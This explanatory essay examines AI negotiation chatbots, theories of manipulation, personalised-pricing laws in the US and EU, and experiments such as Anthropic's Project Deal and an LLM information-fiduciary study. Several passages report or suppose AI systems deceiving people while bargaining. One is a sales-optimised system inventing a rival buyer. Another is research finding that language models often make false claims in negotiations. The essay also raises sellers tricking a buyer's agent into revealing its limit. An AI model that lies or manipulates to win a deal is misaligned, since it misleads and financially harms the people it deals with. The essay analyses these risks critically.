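Carr's poker analogy also gives reason to accept some kinds of counterpart model and object to others. Poker players are allowed to study each other's faces and betting habits, and good players learn a lot that way, but they aren't allowed to mark the cards. A seller who infers the buyer's limit from his offers and messages during the negotiation is reading his face. A seller who has bought records of his income and browsing is closer to marking the cards, because the buyer can't disguise information that he doesn't know she has.

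If bluffing is acceptable, it must be acceptable from both sides. A shopper could falsely tell a chatbot that they had found the same lamp elsewhere for $60. Many people would judge this lie less harshly than a similar lie from the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can be tempting for people with little power, who may have no other way of getting what they want. But this reason for excusing the shopper depends on their disadvantage, while Carr excuses players because they are equals under the rules.

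### Manipulation that nobody intended

A shop could let an AI system test thousands of messages and keep those that led to the most sales. The system might settle on "Someone else is looking at this bicycle", whether or not anyone was. Nobody at the shop told it to lie, and perhaps nobody there read the message, which raises the question of whether anyone has manipulated the buyer.

By Noggle's 1996 account, the shop's system may not be manipulating the buyer. Noggle treats manipulation like lying, which requires the speaker to believe that what he says is false. A person who sincerely says something untrue is mistaken, and an advertiser who truly believed his own exaggerations would not be manipulating anyone. Noggle requires intent for a practical reason, which is that at least one person, the influencer, can then always tell whether manipulation is happening. That reason doesn't apply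 well to software, because the shop's system may have no view about what the buyer ought to believe, and the people who built it may not know what it wrote.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to define manipulation, so it matters that the account's requirement of intent makes it hard to apply to software. One response is to drop that requirement. Another is to keep it and say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation.

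Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is negligent influence. Manipulators influence someone without choosing their method to reveal reasons to that person. Because the definition depends on this missing intention, we can identify manipulation without finding a secret plan. The shop's system fits the definition closely, since it selected its message only for raising sales. So does a language model that learned to bargain by being rewarded for surplus.

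Klenk's account may cover too much, however. The system might have chosen "This frame suits someone of your height", which is true and helpful. It would have selected that message for the same reason as the false one, again without regard to whether the buyer had a good reason to buy. Both Klenk's account and Gorin's therefore imply that the buyer has been manipulated by good advice. Avoiding that conclusion requires a test based on what the message does to the buyer as well as how the system chose it.

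The invented rival misleads the buyer just as much if software came up with it, and he pays the same $85, so he has a complaint about the deal whether or not the software intended this. Intent matters more in deciding whom to blame, and the philosopher Marcia Baron has proposed a lower standard for it than Noggle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how they do it.

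Companies that use language models to negotiate could meet that standard fairly easily. Zhu and colleagues found that language models often make false claims when they bargain. A shop that told such a model only to get the best price wouldn't have intended any particular lie. But if the shop knew how often the model lied and let it negotiate with customers without doing anything about the lying, the shop would be reckless in Baron's sense. A shop that had tested its model, found few false claims and told customers that they were bargaining with software would have a much better defence.

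## Laws and protections for the human side

Lawmakers have mostly addressed tailored offers by regulating how companies set prices, and have largely overlooked bargaining. Some laws require sellers to tell buyers when a price is personalised, and others forbid sellers from using personal data to set it. The European Union also bans certain manipulative AI systems, regardless of what they sell.

A haggling chatbot is a useful test of these laws. Suppose a bicycle shop lists a bicycle at $95 and lets a chatbot negotiate. The chatbot starts each conversation with no information about the buyer, including any account, purchase records or browsing history. One buyer writes that he needs the bicycle by Monday and that the shop across town is closed. The chatbot infers that he would pay about $90 and offers it for $85. Another buyer mentions living on a student budget and gets the same model for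 $70.

| Law | Latest status | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure act | In force since November 2025 | An algorithm uses personal data to set a price |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Notice required since May 2022 | Automated decision-making personalises a price |
| US Federal Trade Commission policy | Draft of August 2026 | A seller hides personalisation from buyers who expect one price for everyone |
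| Maryland's grocery law | In force since October 1, 2026 | A large grocer or delivery service uses personal data to charge someone more for food |
| Connecticut's ban | Signed June 4, 2026 | A retailer or delivery service uses personal data to set individual prices |
| Seattle's ban | Signed in October 2026 | A business uses personal data to charge people different prices |
| New York's One Fair Price Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned as of November 13 | An algorithm uses personal data to offer people different prices |
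| New York City's ban | Passed by the council on November 12, 2026 | A business uses personal data to offer people different prices |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | An AI system manipulates people and causes significant harm |

### Telling buyers that a price is personalised

New York was the first US state to require a notice with each personalised price. According to National Law Review, its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

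The statute, published as New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), protects people who buy for personal, family or household use, so it would not have covered the employers in ZipRecruiter's experiment. It exempts insurers, many financial institutions and some discounts for existing subscribers. The attorney general must send a company a warning letter before seeking a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

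Whether the act covers the bicycle chatbot depends first on the act's definition of personal data, which is any data that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. The buyer's message about Monday comes from his phone, so it probably counts even if he never gives his name. The shop has a slightly better argument that the chatbot isn't an algorithm. The act defines an algorithm as an automated process that uses "a set of rules", and the shop could argue that a language model learned its behaviour from examples instead. A court may well decide that any computer program follows rules of some kind. If the act applies, the chatbot must show the sentence with every price it offers, including each counteroffer.

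Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required a similar notice. An online seller must tell a consumer before the sale if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The seller doesn't have to explain which data it used or what other people pay, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary dynamic pricing. The duty depends on whether the price was personalised, not on how personal data is defined, so the shop couldn't avoid it by arguing that the chat was anonymous. The $85 price closely fits the rule's wording because software chose it for this particular buyer.

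The FTC wants sellers to reveal much more, but only in some markets. Because Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing outright, its draft policy, *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), relies on an existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

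The FTC voted 2–0 to release the draft, and the comment period ended on September 25, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. A final version would not create new law, and the FTC would still have to prove each violation. In October, the FTC also ordered nine food delivery, airline, ride-hailing and retail companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

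The draft applies where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, as on a supermarket shelf or a product page. In these cases, a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on, and which types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. In the FTC's example of an adequate notice, the seller explains that the price reflects the buyer's willingness to pay, estimated from past purchases through the same account. New York's sentence omits both the basis for the personalisation and the types of data used.

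Under the FTC's draft, whether the bicycle chatbot's price is deceptive depends on what the buyer expects. The FTC accepts that personalised prices are normal in some markets, and a buyer who knows he is haggling doesn't expect everyone to pay $85. But if he asks what the bicycle costs and the chatbot just answers "$85", he may take that for the shop's usual price, and the shop's failure to say the price was personalised could then be deceptive. Inventing a rival buyer is a plain false statement, so the FTC wouldn't need the new policy to act against it.

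A notice in the FTC's style might read, "This price is based on what we think you would pay, judging from this chat." The buyer could then start a new chat and sound less eager. A notice that his income or postcode had raised the price would help him less, because he can't easily change either.

Several of the FTC's examples involve people with few good alternatives. In one, a hotel charges a guest more because its data suggests they are travelling to a funeral. In another, a ride-hailing company charges a passenger more because they have no competing app installed. These practices look like exploitation, and disclosure wouldn't fix that, since a mourner who learns why the room costs more still needs it. In these examples, the FTC objects to the lack of disclosure, and for now it takes no position on whether such practices can be unfair when a seller fully discloses them.

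### Limiting the data

Maryland was the first state to restrict personalised prices themselves. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) bars food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular shopper more for food that is exempt from sales tax, which roughly means groceries. The law calls this practice "dynamic pricing", but still allows prices that change with supply and demand, promotions and loyalty prices. A company has 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act, and shoppers can't sue.

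The law doesn't cover the bicycle chatbot because it doesn't sell food. It might cover a supermarket's chatbot, but it bans only "higher" prices, so the supermarket could list a cheese at $10, have its chatbot agree to $8 with most shoppers, and call the $8 a promotion. *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (Inside Privacy, 2026) notes that the ban also doesn't apply if the shopper consents. A chatbot could ask for that consent in its first message.

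Connecticut's ban became law as part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026). It applies to retail sellers and third-party delivery services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. The privacy group EPIC considers it an improvement on Maryland's law in both scope and enforcement, and explains why it supports such bans in *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). A bicycle shop sounds like a retail seller, so whether the ban covers the shop's chatbot would depend on what counts as personal data and which discounts are exempt. New Jersey also has a ban, according to Smalley. Colorado's legislature has considered one, but Smalley's mid-November list of states with bans did not include Colorado.

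New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026. This broader ban would replace the notice the state now requires. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). It was still unsigned on November 13, when Smalley reported that supporters feared she would sign it but weaken its wording. If she signs on the last day, it will take effect in late June 2027.

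The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines surveillance pricing as the use of an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods. Personal data still includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a person or device. The definition of an algorithm now includes computer-generated rules, so the shop can no longer rely on its argument about language models. Read literally, the bill would ban the chatbot's offers of $85 and $70 unless they count as exempt discounts.

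The chatbot's discounts probably don't qualify for the Act's exemption. It covers discounts for members of a loyalty programme, for broad groups such as veterans or teachers who identify themselves, and for customers with a certain purchase history. The seller must disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. Any other reduction based on personal data isn't exempt. The student's $70 comes closest, since students are a broad group. But the shop never announced a student discount, and the chatbot lowered the price because it inferred that this buyer couldn't pay more.

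The Act's main prohibition concerns the "reference price", the price openly offered to the public, and the "consumer price", that price after generally available discounts. The listed $95 is the same for everyone, so the shop could also argue that a haggled price is neither. However, a separate clause prohibits making an "offer" using surveillance pricing, and $85 is an offer. Another clause prohibits collecting personal data for such pricing, so even the question "When do you need it?" could break the law if the chatbot asked it to find out what the buyer would pay.

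On this reading, the Act would outlaw most haggling by software, because a buyer's counteroffer is data linked to that buyer. A human salesperson could hold the same conversation and charge the same $85, since the ban covers only prices set by an algorithm. The Act also applies to individuals who sell things, so a New Yorker whose AI agent offered her old bicycle to different people at different prices might break it too. Legislators probably did not mean to go this far. The Act lets the attorney general write rules for applying it, which could narrow the problem. Until then, the safest chatbot would follow one price schedule for everybody, such as $90 and then $85 for anyone who asks, and ignore what buyers reveal about themselves.

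A violation would cost the shop more than under the current act, with penalties of up to $5,000 for the first and $20,000 for each later one. A court could also order the shop to repay customers. The company that supplied the chatbot would be liable only if it recklessly disregarded how the shop was using the chatbot.

New York City's council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5. Council speaker Julie Menin sponsored the bill and rejected objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The bill would let the city fine companies up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has praised it, but it had not yet become law when Smalley reported on it the day after the vote. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* uses almost the same words as the state Act to describe what triggers the ban. Whether the chatbot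 would be allowed in the city would therefore also depend on whether a chat counts as personal data and whether a haggled reduction counts as a genuine discount. The same questions would arise under Seattle's ban.

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that shoppers are losing the advantage they had when shops set prices without knowing who would buy. A chatbot that knows only what a buyer types takes away less of that advantage than one with a file on him. In Carr's poker analogy, the first chatbot studies the buyer's face but doesn't mark the cards. The One Fair Price Act doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of chatbot.

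### Banning manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they set prices or use personal data. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

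The chatbot's $85 offer doesn't seem to meet the first condition, since it is no more deceptive than the bicycle seller's silent offer. His hurry probably isn't the kind of vulnerability the second ban covers, though extreme poverty could be.

If the chatbot invented a rival buyer, the technique would be deceptive, but the harm would still be small. A buyer who pays $85 for a bicycle worth $90 to him has paid perhaps $20 more than he would have in a better bargain. The same lie in the sale of a house or a loan could cost someone their savings, and the ban would be much more likely to apply.

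Intent matters less in Article 5 than in some philosophical accounts of manipulation. The ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a shop couldn't defend a chatbot that had learned to mislead people just by showing that nobody intended harm. But the article also uses the word "purposefully", and people could still argue about whose purpose counts when software chose the technique.

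An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is more useful against small lies, such as an invented deadline for buying a bicycle. It prohibits falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush a consumer's decision. It covers both human sellers and chatbots, and it applies even if the consumer suffers no significant harm.

### Discounts and the people who depend on them

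The pricing bans generally exempt some discounts. The sponsor of the New York bill argues that shoppers rely on loyalty and membership offers (New York State Senate, 2026), and the bill preserves these if sellers offer them fairly and under clearly disclosed criteria. Disclosure lets buyers decide whether to qualify, as when a shop announces 10% off for anyone who has bought from it three times. If the shop instead uses an algorithm to quietly give 10% off to customers predicted to leave, a loyal customer pays more without learning why.

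Business groups argued that the exemptions were too narrow. *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), from the Business Council of New York State, lists popular offers that the council expected the state to lose under an earlier version of the One Fair Price Act. The legislature then changed the bill to protect several of those offers.

| Discount | Under the version that passed |
|---|---|
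| Birthday offer | Allowed if the customer gave the date and the shop discloses the offer |
| Senior discount applied automatically | Allowed if the customer gave their age and the shop tells them they qualify |
| Offer to win back a former customer | Allowed if it relies only on purchases from that shop and the shop discloses this |
| Extra 10% off a coat left in an online cart | Banned, because it relies on browsing |
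| Restaurant deal chosen from past orders and neighbourhood | Probably banned, because it combines purchases with other data |

The coat discount is the hardest loss to dismiss. A shopper who hesitates after adding the coat to the cart may find the full price too high and need the discount to buy it.

A ban can take low prices away from people who need them. Suppose the bicycle shop pays $40 for each bicycle and charges commuters $90 and students $65. A ban forces it to choose one price. If it has two students for every commuter, its profit on the three sales is $75 at $65, but only $50 at $90 because the students don't buy. It therefore charges $65, and the commuter saves $25. If it has three commuters for every student, its profit is $100 at $65 and $150 at $90. It therefore charges $90, so the commuters save nothing and the student goes without a bicycle.

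A ban on personalised prices could leave most buyers a little worse off while protecting a minority from large losses. Most employers on ZipRecruiter and most taxi riders in Prague would have gained from personalised prices, even though each group's total surplus would have fallen. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends partly on who would otherwise bear the large losses.

The shop could solve the student's problem with an announced discount, listing the bicycle at $90 and taking $25 off for any student who asked. But the commuter would still pay $90, so the exemption preserves the low price while also allowing part of the practice that the ban was meant to stop.

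The Business Council would exempt all personalised discounts, though it agrees that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price. But a company that plans to give many discounts can start from a higher standard price. The One Fair Price Act limits this by requiring a reference price to be one that the shop has openly offered for a substantial and recent period. A shop can meet that requirement with a high price that few people pay, so the conditions on discounts matter too. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Connecticut's surveillance pricing bill into law* urges Connecticut to tighten its exemptions so that businesses can't profile people in secret and call the result a discount.

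### An agent of one's own

An AI agent that bargains for a buyer, like the one CarEdge offers, doesn't get tired and can check every shop in town before it answers. But the seller may have a better agent.

Anthropic tested unequal agents in Project Deal, its December 2025 market for employees' belongings. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the participants. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, went ahead.

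To estimate the value of a better agent, Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction, so owners had no obvious way to make up for a weaker model with firmer instructions.

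Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Complaints in both directions could cancel out to an average near the middle, but another result also suggests that people barely noticed the difference and so would have no reason to replace an agent that was doing badly. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

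The participants were colleagues trading small items, and each had a $100 budget from Anthropic. A company selling to strangers would have more reason to invest in a strong agent, and most customers could be less sure of a fair deal. Anthropic also warns that sellers might trick a buyer's agent into revealing information. Sellers have a reason to try, because the buyer has probably told the agent the most they would pay.

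People may also prefer a less effective kind of help. *Choose Your Agent* compared an adviser that suggests moves, a coach that reviews a person's own bargaining, and a delegate that negotiates for the person. More than 200 people took part, according to the summary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better results with the delegate. Their reluctance to delegate may be reasonable, since a delegate in Project Deal bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

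### An AI that both sides confide in

A neutral intermediary can also protect both parties. Each party tells it things they wouldn't tell the other, and it looks for a deal that both would prefer. The legal term for someone with a duty to protect such confidences is "information fiduciary."

The law scholars Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko tested this in January 2026 and published the results on December 1 in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They recruited 344 people online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement, and the instructions stressed that they weren't competing with each other for it.

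In half the experiment, pairs negotiated as usual. In the other half, each member of a pair that reached a deal then had a private conversation with GPT-4.1 about what mattered to them. The interviewer could see the deal and the transcript, but not the person's secret instructions. A second GPT-4.1 agent read both interviews and drafted a new contract, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

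Of the 75 pairs who received a new contract and finished the study, 65 adopted it. In nine more, only one side accepted. The new contracts left the price unchanged in 73 cases and lowered it in the other two. They mostly added terms that people had left out, such as when to pay, who would handle the transfer, and what the seller guaranteed. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained anything besides a price.

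| Average rating, out of 7 | Ordinary negotiation | With the fiduciary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Fairness to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the experiment can't show how much the new terms were worth, because nobody had to carry out the contract and the researchers measured opinions rather than gains. People in the ordinary negotiations also had no conversation afterwards, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the new deal was good for both sides.

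Still, 87% is a high acceptance rate compared with earlier attempts. In the negotiation system Inspire, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it afterwards. The pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, and the software relied on preferences they had stated before negotiating. GPT-4.1 instead asked people what they wanted after they had reached a deal, and wrote the new contract for them.

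The timing also explains why people would be willing to talk. Before the price is fixed, a buyer with an urgent deadline has to hide it because the seller could hold out for a higher price. Afterwards, she can reveal it and ask for a quick transfer, and the original price stands unless she agrees to change it. An auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang (a different Yang) found a similar pattern. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most, and it was also the cheapest for them. Only 42% recommended it before the auction, when competition would have passed the savings to the buyer, but 94% of winners recommended it afterwards.

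Leaks can still do harm after the price is fixed. Suppose the bicycle buyer and seller have agreed on $65, and delivery would cost the seller $5 and be worth $15 to the buyer. A fiduciary that knows both figures could propose delivery for $10. If it leaked the $15 figure, she could reject the proposal and ask for $14. A leak of his $90 limit would be worse if they were still discussing the price, since she could ask for up to $25 more. If they deal with each other regularly, she could use his limit in the next negotiation even if it leaked after the first price was fixed.

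Each side therefore has to trust that the fiduciary will not reveal its limit, either directly or through what it proposes. A suggestion to deliver on Sunday night, for example, would reveal that one side is in a hurry. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the agent that drafted the contract read both sides' interviews, but the researchers measured satisfaction and contract terms, not whether the agent leaked information. If people suspected the agent of leaking, they would have reason to tell it no more than they tell each other, which would leave it little information to work with.

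Whoever runs the fiduciary also needs to have no stake in the price. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to its users while it has to make money from them for its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko reply that their fiduciary serves two people in one transaction and doesn't profit from either person's information. That is true of a university experiment, but a marketplace that took a percentage of each sale would gain from higher prices. The One Fair Price Act would stop such a marketplace from using what a New York buyer told it in confidence in its own pricing algorithm. The Act would help the buyer much less if the marketplace passed that information to a private seller who set her own price by hand.
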